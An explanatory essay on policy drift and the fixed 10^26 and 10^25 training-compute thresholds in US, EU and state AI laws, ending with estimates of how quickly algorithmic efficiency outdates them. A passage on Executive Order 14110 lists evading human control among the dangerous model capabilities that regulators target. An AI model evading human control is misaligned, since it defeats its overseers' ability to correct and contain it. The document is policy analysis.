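# Policy drift and fixed compute thresholds in AI law

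## What is policy drift, and what is a training-compute threshold?

Policy drift is a change in what a law or public program does while its text stays the same. Conditions change, nobody updates the rule, and after some years it protects fewer people, or burdens more, than legislators intended. Political scientists developed the idea by studying the American welfare state and later applied it to labor law, infrastructure and schools. It matters for artificial intelligence because several AI laws, including the European Union's AI Act, impose certain duties on a model only if its developer used more than a fixed amount of computation to train it, usually 10^25 or 10^26 arithmetic operations. This amount is a training-compute threshold. It stays the same in the law while developers train with more computation every year and get more capability from each operation.

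### Drift and conversion

Policy drift is Jacob Hacker's term for "changes in the operation or effect of policies" that occur without significant change in the policies' structure. By the early 2000s, research on the welfare state had found that governments in rich countries had cut few social programs despite two decades of political attack. Hacker (2004), a political scientist at Yale, agreed in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* that the formal rules had changed little, but argued that the risks the programs existed to cover had changed. American earnings had become less stable, divorce and single parenthood more common, and employer health insurance harder for low-paid workers to get. As a result, programs that Congress had built around a household with one steady male wage covered a smaller part of what could go wrong in a family's finances.

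Hacker, Pierson and Thelen (2015), in *Drift and conversion*, restated the idea and made deliberate choice part of the definition. For them, drift means that political actors keep a policy unchanged on purpose while conditions around it change, so that it comes to have different effects. The 2004 article had allowed that drift may sometimes be wholly inadvertent.

They contrast drift with conversion, in which people redirect a policy toward purposes its makers never intended. Their example is the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, which Congress passed to break up business trusts "in restraint of trade". Corporations then persuaded federal courts that union organizing was itself a restraint of trade. This changed how the Act was interpreted but not its wording, whereas in drift both stay the same and only the circumstances change.

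Hacker (2004) explains which of the two to expect by considering someone who dislikes what a policy currently does. That person can seek a different result within the existing rule or try to replace it. The first is easy if the rule gives wide discretion to the people who carry it out and has few organized defenders. The second is hard wherever many separate bodies must agree, as in the United States, with its two chambers of Congress, its president and its often divided parties. Each route can be easy or hard, which gives four possible outcomes.

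| | Little discretion, strong defenders | Wide discretion, weak defenders |
|---|---|---|
| **Statute hard to change** | Drift. Existing social programs cover a shrinking share of people's risks. | Conversion. Employers reshape the workplace benefits that the tax code subsidizes. |
| **Statute easy to change** | Layering. Legislators add a new policy beside the old one, such as tax breaks for private retirement accounts. | Revision. Congress replaces the policy outright, as with welfare in 1996. |

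The top row matters most for a law with a number in it. A public pension's formula, for example, may fix nearly every detail of what a worker receives. An official who thinks the formula is outdated cannot adjust it, and a deadlocked legislature will not rewrite it. The policy's effect can then change only through outside conditions, and those changes go uncorrected. Under the same legislature, a tax break might instead let employers decide which benefits to offer, to whom, and whether to offer any. Employers can respond to new conditions immediately. The policy's effect changes just as much, but through their decisions. Discretion can therefore keep a rule suited to current conditions, but it can equally make the rule serve purposes that nobody legislated.

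A compute threshold written into a statute sits far to the left of the grid because officials can't interpret 10^26 as 10^25. If the statute lets an agency amend the figure, the law moves to the right, making conversion more likely and drift less likely.

### A wage fixed in dollars

The US federal minimum wage, which Hacker and colleagues use as their simple example of drift, shows the arithmetic. Congress sets the wage in dollars and has never tied it to prices. The last increase brought it to $7.25 an hour in July 2009. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' consumer price index for urban households averaged 214.5 in 2009 and 313.7 in 2024, a rise of 46 percent. So the 2024 wage, in 2009 money, was

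$7.25 × 214.5 / 313.7 = $4.96.

The minimum wage had lost a little under a third of its purchasing power in fifteen years. To offset that loss, Congress would have had to raise it to about $10.60.

No member of Congress had to vote for that cut. A bill to lower the wage by a third would have needed sponsors, hearings and a recorded vote, and its supporters would have had to defend it to voters. Opponents of a higher wage only had to block bills that would have raised it. The Labor Department has no power to set a different minimum, so this is a case of drift rather than conversion. A clause indexing the wage to inflation would have prevented the cut, as several states have shown with their own minimum wages.

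Drift can start with an oversight rather than deliberate opposition. In 1974 Congress passed the Employee Retirement Income Security Act, a law mainly about pensions. A clause that hardly anyone noticed exempted employers' self-financed health plans from state regulation. Employers saw the advantage and rushed to set up such plans. When states later tried to extend coverage to the uninsured, they could not regulate a growing part of the market, and by then employers had a reason to defend the clause. Hacker calls employers' success in blocking its revision a textbook example of politically mediated drift.

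### When an outdated rule counts as drift

In both examples, a rule aged while people could see what was happening, had a fix available, and did not apply it. *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker, 2020) lists the signs scholars use to identify drift in practice: the policy's effects depend heavily on its context, it does not update automatically, its effects change measurably over a reasonable period, realistic revisions existed, and opponents had the means to block them. These signs reduce to a three-part test.

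1. Conditions outside the rule have changed its effect, while its text and the official reading of it have stayed the same.
2. The change was known to those who could update the rule, and a workable remedy was available.
3. The update did not happen, either because opponents blocked it or because nobody carried it through.

Hacker measures drift by the gap between a policy's original aims and its present effects, and he warns against assuming that a policy should adjust to every change around it. The aim of the minimum wage is reasonably clear, but the aim of a compute threshold is less so. A growing list of covered models is a departure if legislators meant to reach only the handful of largest models at any time, but it may be exactly what they wanted if they meant to reach every model with a certain level of ability.

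The second part separates drift from obsolescence. Suppose a legislature sets a threshold in the spring and a new training method makes it useless by the autumn, before anyone has measured the effect or drafted an amendment. The rule is out of date, but it has not yet drifted in the sense used here, because nobody has had the chance to update it and declined. It would count as drift once the measurements were public and a proposed amendment had failed. A rule can also drift without becoming useless. The federal minimum wage still binds employers in many places, but it does less for the people who earn it.

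This test is stricter than Hacker's 2004 usage, which would include purely accidental cases. It is also harder to apply, because people often dispute what was known, and those who gain from an old number have reason to call its effects uncertain. Galvin and Hacker similarly observe that voters are hard to mobilize against inaction because the argument depends on what would have happened if the legislature had acted. But a test that counted every aging number as drift would show only that the number is old.

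The third part covers neglect as well as obstruction. Galvin and Hacker write that drift "does not require active blocking". Supporters of an update may lack the votes or spend their effort on something else. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because an organized opponent will also fight an easier amendment procedure, while a busy legislature might welcome one.

### What drift does to politics

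Most research on drift had looked at the people who benefit when a rule stays the same, but Galvin and Hacker studied those who lose. They followed four American policies from the mid-twentieth century onward, choosing two where the fixed rule had come to do less and two where it had come to do more.

Their clearest case of a rule whose effect shrank is the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which governs unions in private business and which Congress last revised in 1959. Union membership in the private sector fell from about a third of workers in the 1940s to 6.4 percent in 2018. Reform bills won majorities in both houses in the 1990s, but filibusters in the Senate blocked them. Supporters of workers' rights then looked for other venues, but the Act blocked many of them because the Supreme Court reads it as displacing state law on the same matters. States could not write their own rules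 for collective bargaining in private firms, but they did pass employment laws, which give individual workers minimum standards and a right to sue.

Employment law was a worse substitute in ways its supporters knew about. It gives workers no collective voice, and where a union contract sends grievances to private arbitration, workers may lose the state-law protections. New organizations also formed, including worker centers for day laborers, domestic workers and others whom the 1935 Act leaves out. They drew on the same limited pool of money as the unions and did not always get along with them. So the unrevised Act did less itself and also limited what others could do.

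In health insurance, by contrast, drift ended in a new law. Between 1965 and 2010 Congress repeatedly failed to extend coverage broadly, while employers dropped it. The share of workers insured through their employer fell by almost ten percentage points between 2000 and 2007 alone. By then some of those who had gained from the drift were uneasy. Insurers were losing their main customers, hospitals were treating more patients who could not pay, and a growing movement wanted the government to replace private insurance entirely. Massachusetts had meanwhile passed its own reform. Parts of the industry decided that a moderate federal law was the safer choice and worked with Democrats on the one that passed in 2010. Drift in cash welfare for poor families also ended in reform, but there the program had grown. The number of families on the rolls rose fivefold between 1962 and 1995, 43 states obtained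 federal permission to experiment, and those experiments served as templates for the 1996 law.

Disability insurance also expanded, from 0.18 percent of the workforce in 1957 to 4.7 percent in 2016, as women entered the labor force, the population aged, and officials began to judge claims more generously after a 1984 act. That last change makes the case partly one of conversion. The expansion led to more disability lawyers, self-help groups and advocacy organizations that defended the program, while the business groups that had opposed it at the start largely lost interest. Congress has never reworked the program's basic design.

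Galvin and Hacker chose large, well-documented cases of drift and then looked for its consequences. They added a milder case, housing policy, and found the same effects in weaker form, but they had no case without drift for comparison. New advocacy groups and state experiments appear in American politics for many reasons, and they say that drift shapes such reactions without being their only cause. All the cases are American and run over decades. I think the pattern is a good guide to what to look for: losers who move to other venues, substitutes that fit badly, and occasionally a winner who changes sides.

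Drift can also make the rule harder to defend. In *Layering and Drift*, a blog post on Hacker's work, Farrell (2005) argued that a social program becomes harder to defend as it strays from the needs that inspired it, and that its opponents may eventually win the repeal they could not get at the start.

### Counting a training run

Compute thresholds are measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is one basic arithmetic step on numbers that a computer stores in a form like scientific notation. Some laws also count steps on whole numbers. FLOP measures the amount of computation done, while FLOP per second measures how fast a chip works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, compares the two to the distance a car has covered and its speed.

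Training compute is the total number of such operations that go into making a model. It follows from four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training.

A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years, to reach 10^26 operations. A cluster of 20,000 such chips would take about 58 days at full speed. Real clusters fall short of their rated maximum, and at half speed the same cluster would take about 116 days.

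The formula does not settle which computation to count. Developers first pre-train a model on a very large body of data, which gives it general knowledge, and then improve it by further training on narrower material or on human feedback. Pistillo and colleagues found no agreed standard for what to include. Published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run and leave out trial runs and later improvement. The EU AI Act counts all computation meant to raise the model's capabilities before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Two laws with the same numerical threshold can therefore cover different models. Neither count includes inference, the computation that a finished model uses each time it answers. A single answer takes far less computation than training. One estimate that Pistillo and colleagues cite puts the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's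 language model of 2020, at 3 × 10^23 operations and a single inference at 3 × 10^11, a trillion times less.

Regulators are interested in training compute because models tend to improve as it increases. When developers use more compute to train a model with more adjustable parameters on more data, its errors in predicting text fall along a fairly smooth curve. Researchers fit equations called scaling laws to these curves. In a common form, the error equals a fixed floor plus a term that shrinks as a small power of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute removes a similar fraction of the error above the floor. Particular abilities, including dangerous ones, follow compute more loosely than prediction error does, and Pistillo and colleagues note occasional surprising leaps.

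Scaling also gave developers a reason to use more compute. Pistillo and colleagues report an estimate that the compute used to train notable models grew by a factor of four to five each year between 2010 and May 2024. At that pace it rises tenfold in about a year and a half, whereas the prices that eroded the minimum wage took fifteen years to rise by half. Unlike the minimum wage, a compute threshold can drift in two directions. Larger training runs put more models above the threshold, perhaps including ones that legislators never had in mind (over-coverage). Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, so such a model may fall below the threshold (under-coverage).

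### Why lawmakers chose compute

OpenAI and Microsoft suggested thresholds of this kind in May 2023, and President Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained the first one to take effect. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then the EU had adopted its own threshold.

The attraction of a compute threshold is largely practical. A regulator who wants safety tests before release needs to know which developers to approach before their models are finished, and a developer can calculate the compute of a planned run from the formula above. Afterward, the regulator can check that figure against the hardware and running time, without anyone having to agree on what makes a model "advanced" or "dangerous". Compute is also harder to avoid than any particular technique, because all training requires it. A run large enough to cross the threshold costs millions of dollars and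 usually needs specialized chips, so the law doesn't reach universities, small firms and individual researchers.

These are good reasons to prefer a number that officials can administer. But that number is connected to danger only through the link between compute and performance, which weakens whenever somebody finds a more efficient way to train. The threshold also protects small developers less over time. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years. If that continued, a run of 10^26 operations would cost a tenth as much after seven years, and the same statutory threshold would cover developers with a tenth of the budget. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want a threshold to serve as a first filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with a mechanism for updating it.

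## Which AI laws set a compute threshold, and who may change it?

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, combined a compute threshold with the kind of updating mechanism that Pistillo and colleagues recommend. The order (Federal Register, 2023) directed the secretary of commerce to define which models and computing clusters companies must report, and to update that definition regularly. Until the secretary did so, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Three states have since written this placeholder number into statutes, and none has given an agency the same clear power to change it.

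### The executive order of 2023

The reporting duties concerned "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined as models that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. The examples include helping non-experts make biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control. The order used computation as a stand-in for these abilities. A company above the threshold had to keep the government informed about its training runs, how it secured them, who held the model's weights (the numerical values a model learns in training), and how the model performed when testers tried to make it do harm.

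For models that learn mainly from biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold of 10^26. Companies also had to report computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the general threshold in 10^6 seconds, or just under 12 days. The reports thus let the government see where a company could train a covered model within weeks.

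The order gives no reason for choosing 10^26, but the circumstances of 2023 make the choice easier to understand. In July of that year, *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Markus Anderljung and other policy researchers, had offered 10^26 operations as an example of a simple legal definition. The figure was also above anything then on the market. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the compute behind published models, puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the threshold. A limit of 10^25 would have covered a product already on sale, while 10^27, at the growth rates of the time, would have covered nothing for two or three years. The chosen threshold would first apply to the next generation of models, though nobody had shown that danger begins at that scale.

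President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, when its compute threshold had been in force for less than fifteen months. The Commerce Department had proposed a reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finalized it. The revocation was repeal rather than drift because an open decision ended the reporting duty.

### The European presumption

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 floating-point operations, and gives it a weaker legal role. The Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models available. It presumes that a model above the threshold has such capabilities. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may then argue that its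 model is an exception, and the Commission decides.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 operations, on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It considers the model's size, data, test results and reach, including whether at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. So if better algorithms produce a highly capable model at 5 × 10^24 operations, the Commission can still bring it under the rules. A state law with a fixed definition cannot cover a model below its threshold, however capable the model is.

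Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

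Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. The Commission may raise or lower the threshold, but Parliament or the Council can block the change. Whether the Commission should change it became disputed in 2026.

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines use a lower threshold of 10^23 operations, together with the ability to generate text, speech, images or video, to decide which models count as general-purpose at all. The guidelines are not binding law, and the Commission can revise them without anyone's consent.

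### California's two attempts

Senate Bill 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It would also have covered anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors every year.

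As chips became cheaper, a run of 10^26 operations would still have met the compute condition but would eventually have cost less than $100 million, so the law would no longer have covered it. This would have kept small developers out, but it would also have exempted models no less capable than those covered earlier. The bill adjusted its dollar amounts for inflation and required a state agency to set the compute figures by regulation from 2027. On paper, that left less room for drift than any later state law did.

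Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous.

A year later he signed Senate Bill 53, also by Wiener, which still uses a compute threshold, defining a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward for good results) or other material modification. The law dropped the earlier bill's cost condition, shutdown requirement and audits. It took effect on January 1, 2026, as the first state law to require standardized safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*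 (2026).

The lighter duties of SB 53 apply to every developer above the compute threshold. They include publishing a report on each new frontier model, reporting serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and not punishing employees who raise concerns. The heavier duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Such a developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and summarize its risk assessments.

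SB 1047 would have delegated the power to change the threshold, but SB 53 leaves it with the legislature. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes. On Hacker's grid, this moves the law from conversion toward drift, because officials will know every year whether the threshold is out of date but won't be able to correct it.

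### New York and Illinois adopt the same definition

New York started with a broader definition. According to the legal news service JD Supra, the original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost over $100 million. It also covered smaller models distilled from them, if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million. Distillation means training a small model on a large one's outputs, which gives it similar abilities with much less computation.

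Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and the amended act became law on March 27, 2026. It follows California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Removing the cost condition made the law broader, since a cheap run above 10^26 now counts, but removing the distillation clause made it narrower, because a distilled model may need only a small fraction of that compute. Companies that only use or build on other developers' models remain outside the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

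The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Such authority normally lets an agency fill in a statute's details but not contradict its words. Unless a clause specifically allows the office to redefine "frontier model", only the legislature can change the 10^26 figure.

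Illinois followed in July 2026 with Senate Bill 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It has the same compute threshold as California's law and counts the same stages of training. It also has the same $500 million revenue threshold, with no clause adjusting it for inflation. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the compute threshold to Executive Order 14110, which had been void for a year and a half by then. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the third state to adopt a common template.

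Illinois added duties for large developers. From January 2027 they must file a disclosure statement with the state and pay a fee. From 2028 they must also publish their risk framework and pay for an annual independent audit, which the law firm Latham & Watkins calls the first such requirement in the United States. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also bars cities and counties from regulating frontier models.

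The power to update is weaker here than in California. This state's emergency management agency must send the legislature an annual report that includes any recommended changes to the Act, but the first report is not due until January 1, 2029. If training compute kept growing at the rate Pistillo and colleagues report, training runs would by then use about 30 to 55 times as much compute as when the law passed. The common template is another obstacle, because a state that changed its threshold alone would break the alignment that New York rewrote its law to achieve.

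### Two federal texts of 2026

Bills in Congress have also used a 10^26 threshold. Biometric Update, a trade publication, described an autumn 2025 proposal that would have the Energy Department test every model above it. The Trump administration has been trying to limit state AI laws, and the president's executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025) directed the Justice Department to challenge some of them in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the three state thresholds stand.

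Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), has no compute figure. It directs agencies to build a classified set of tests of AI models' cyberattack and defense abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers may voluntarily ask the government whether a model qualifies and, if it does, give agencies access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly bars using these provisions to create a mandatory license.

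This kind of threshold doesn't weaken as algorithms improve, because it measures ability directly. But it measures only cyber ability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen might fall outside it. The government could also expand or narrow the scope without public notice or consultation (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Such a change would be conversion, and outsiders might never learn of it.

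The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on July 23, returns to a threshold of 10^26 operations. As in the state laws, the count includes the original training run and later modifications. All developers above the threshold would have to report on their models and on safety incidents. Two tiers of heavier duties would depend on a developer's finances over the preceding 36 months.

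- A large developer has gross revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a risk framework, file a disclosure statement and hire an auditor every year.
- A very large developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. It must also submit to continuing assessment by a federally licensed verification organization, with a report at least every six months.

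Under the federal bill's spending condition, a start-up that has raised billions from investors but sells little would be a large developer, though it would escape the heavier duties in California, New York and Illinois. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that an earlier discussion draft, from June, used a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue.

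The bill has the most detailed updating clause of any American text since SB 1047. It lets a new under secretary of commerce for AI security "increase" the compute threshold and the dollar amounts by regulation, but gives no power to lower them. The under secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years, decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons. A new figure could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

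Only Congress could lower the compute threshold, and this limit fits badly with the bill's own criteria. The under secretary must choose the level that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and excludes the rest. The factors to consider include inflation, the cost of training, and advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency. Inflation is a reason to raise the dollar amounts, and cheaper hardware is a reason to raise the compute threshold, but algorithmic progress is a reason to lower it. The under secretary can therefore correct a compute threshold that covers too many models, but not one that comes to cover too few as algorithms improve.

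The under secretary would have some indirect influence over which models meet the threshold. Compute spent on a "substantial modification" counts toward it, and the bill directs the under secretary to write the criteria for what is substantial. A broad definition could bring more models over the threshold without changing the number.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill was in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in mid-September and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. The June draft would also have preempted state laws on how developers build AI models. The preemption would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it. Trahan's office told Saxena that the legislation would federalize the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If it did, states could not set a lower compute threshold while the preemption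 lasted.

The table is current as of early October 2026. For the state laws and the federal bill, "all training" means the original run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other significant modifications by the developer.

| Instrument | Threshold | What counts | Other conditions | Main duties | Status | Who may change the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10^26; 10^23 for mainly biological data | Training; stages not specified | None | Report training, security and test results | Revoked January 2025 | Secretary of commerce, up or down |
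| EU AI Act (August 2024) | 10^25, as a rebuttable presumption | All compute meant to raise capabilities before release | None; Commission can designate smaller models | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | In force; duties since August 2025 | Commission, up or down, unless Parliament or Council objects |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26; 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model | Training or fine-tuning | Cost above $100 million; $10 million for fine-tuning | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, audits | Vetoed September 2024 | State agency, from 2027 |
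| California SB 53 (September 2025) | 10^26 | All training | Revenue above $500 million for heavier duties | Model reports, incident reports; risk framework for large developers | In force since January 2026 | Legislature; Department of Technology recommends |
| New York RAISE Act (amended March 2026) | 10^26 | All training | Revenue above $500 million for heavier duties | As in California, with incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect January 2027 | Legislature; financial regulator has general rulemaking power |
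| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | None; classified cyber tests | Not applicable | Developer takes part voluntarily | Early government access to the model | In force | Director of the National Security Agency sets the test level |
| Illinois SB 315 (July 2026) | 10^26 | All training | Revenue above $500 million for heavier duties | As in California, plus annual audits and a disclosure statement | Takes effect January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Legislature; state agency recommends, from 2029 |
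| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | 10^26 | All training | Two tiers by revenue and AI spending | Model and incident reports; audits and licensed assessment for bigger developers | In committee | Under secretary of commerce, upward only; otherwise Congress |

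## How much does algorithmic progress lower the compute a given capability needs?

The 10^26 figure has not changed since the 2023 executive order, but 10^26 operations yield more capability every year. *Algorithmic efficiency* is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. It rises when researchers find a better model design, a better way to divide compute between a larger model and more text, or better training data. Published estimates of the increase range from about twofold to sixtyfold per year, so how quickly a fixed threshold becomes outdated depends heavily on which estimate is right.

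Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that *effective compute* is a run's training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. It is therefore measured in operations, the same unit as the threshold. If efficiency has tripled since 2023, a run of 10^26 operations today has an effective compute of 3 × 10^26 in 2023 terms, because a developer using 2023 methods would have needed three times as many operations for the same result.

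### The decay formula

Suppose the first developer to reach some capability, such as finding serious flaws in web browsers, uses K operations to train the model. If efficiency grows by a factor g each year, another developer needs K/g a year later and K/g² after two years. After t years,

compute needed = K / g^t.

A legal threshold T stops covering the capability once this amount has fallen to T. Solving K / g^t = T for t gives

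t = ln(K/T) / ln(g).

A capability that first needed 10^27 operations starts at ten times the threshold in California, New York and Illinois. Coverage ends when the compute it needs falls to the threshold. That takes ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1 years, if efficiency triples each year, and ln 10 / ln 6, or about 1.3 years, if it grows sixfold each year.

At a given rate of progress, the coverage period depends only on the ratio K/T, so a lower threshold covers the same capability for longer. Under the EU's 10^25 threshold the ratio is 100 instead of 10, which doubles the two periods to about 4.2 and 2.6 years. A capability that needs exactly the threshold amount of compute loses coverage almost immediately. GPT-4 used an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the EU threshold. On this arithmetic, a developer could have matched it with less than 10^25 operations about eight months later at the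 threefold rate, or five months later at the sixfold rate. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so both dates fall before the AI Act entered into force.

The same formula can be applied to the 2023 threshold of 10^26 operations. At a threefold gain per year, the compute requirement falls by a factor of 30 over the roughly 3.1 years from the end of October 2023 to the start of December 2026. A capability that needed 10^26 operations at the start of that period would need about 3 × 10^24 at the end. At a sixfold gain per year, it would need about 4 × 10^23, close to the 3 × 10^23 that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020.

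K is the compute the first developer used, which may be far more than necessary. xAI's Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week apart in February 2025 with similar benchmark scores, but Epoch AI estimates that Claude used much less compute. The difference did not come from a large algorithmic discovery made that week. Requirements also fall in jumps when someone releases a model that needs less compute, rather than along a smooth curve, and g may differ from one capability to another.

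### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

People use "algorithmic progress" for two different quantities. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, separates them in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

Catch-up progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. Researchers can measure it directly from release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. Frontier progress is the gain that better methods bring to the most advanced models, beyond what they gain from more compute. Measuring it requires a counterfactual, such as how well the methods of 2023 would have performed with the compute of 2026. Nobody has run that experiment, so researchers train families of smaller models and extrapolate.

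Followers have advantages that a leader lacks. They know that the goal is reachable, they may know roughly how the leader reached it, and they can distill an existing strong model into a smaller one. Epoch AI points out that distillation does little for the leader, because it reduces the compute needed for an existing level of capability but doesn't raise the highest level that a given amount of compute can reach. Scher notes, however, that if extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns at the frontier, a better method is worth more compute there, so frontier progress expressed as a compute multiplier could also be large.

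The g in the decay formula is a catch-up rate, but comparing the effective compute of successive leading models requires a frontier rate. If a catch-up rate of 20 were used for the leaders, a developer that kept its compute constant for two years would appear to have increased its effective compute 400-fold, although much of that rate reflects other developers reproducing what the leader already had. Conversely, putting a frontier rate of 3 into the decay formula would imply that a tenfold margin lasts about two years, when followers might close it in nine months.

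### What the measurements found

For several years the standard estimate was a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency per year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues gathered results on how well more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted the next piece of text in a standard collection. They fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each unit of training data counts for more every year, and estimated the rate of growth from the results. The fitted rate implies that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

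The estimate covers only pre-training and stops before the models that current laws address. Epoch AI also acknowledges, in an essay by someone who worked on the 2024 paper, that the method treats all developers as equally good at any given date, though some plainly have better methods and data than others. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result substantially in either direction. A later calculation on updated data kept the central figure of 3 but widened the interval to between 1.5 and 64.

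Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with another weakness. Models soon reach full marks on any one benchmark, so no single test can track them for long. The team combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale, on which GPT-4 stands at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as

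C = k ln(F) + b,

where k is the value of additional compute and b stands for the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, on the assumption that models within a generation differ in size but not in recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer could therefore reach the same C each year with less compute by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

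The weak point is k, because the result depends on it exponentially. The first two Llama generations give yearly gains of 5 and 4 times, but Llama 3.1 gives 20, which the team could not explain. Their full range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. When they looked only at models that used the best methods for their date, rather than at the most capable models, the central figure rose to 9. They deliberately excluded distilled models, so the result is closer to frontier progress than to catch-up. More direct estimates in an appendix, which they considered less reliable, found that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of 2 to 400 each year, with a median of about 10.

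Scher thinks the direct method is better for catch-up because it uses more models and doesn't depend on k. He took his scores from an index of ten benchmarks compiled by the company Artificial Analysis. For each of a series of score levels, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. For models released between 2023 and 2025, the median line shows the compute requirement falling by a factor of 16 a year. A mean that gives more weight to the levels he trusted most shows it falling by a factor of 57. The rate varies widely between levels, with the requirement falling twofold a year at a score of 50 and about 30,000-fold a year at 45.

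As a check, he compared two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, outperformed Qwen2.5-72B with roughly a tenth of the compute, which is equivalent to about a 40-fold reduction per year. Two models from one company can't establish a general rate, but the comparison doesn't depend on a fitted line.

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, challenged the estimate in the comments on the post. He suspected that two models had driven the result, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had made up for inefficient methods with enormous runs. Scher repeated the calculation without them. The mean fell to 44, the median stayed at 16, and Shah conceded the point. His other objections hold up better. Newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks. They are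 also more likely to be reasoning models, which compute at length before answering, so the extra compute needed to use them offsets part of the apparent saving in training compute. Even so, he agreed that a threefold gain is too low for catch-up.

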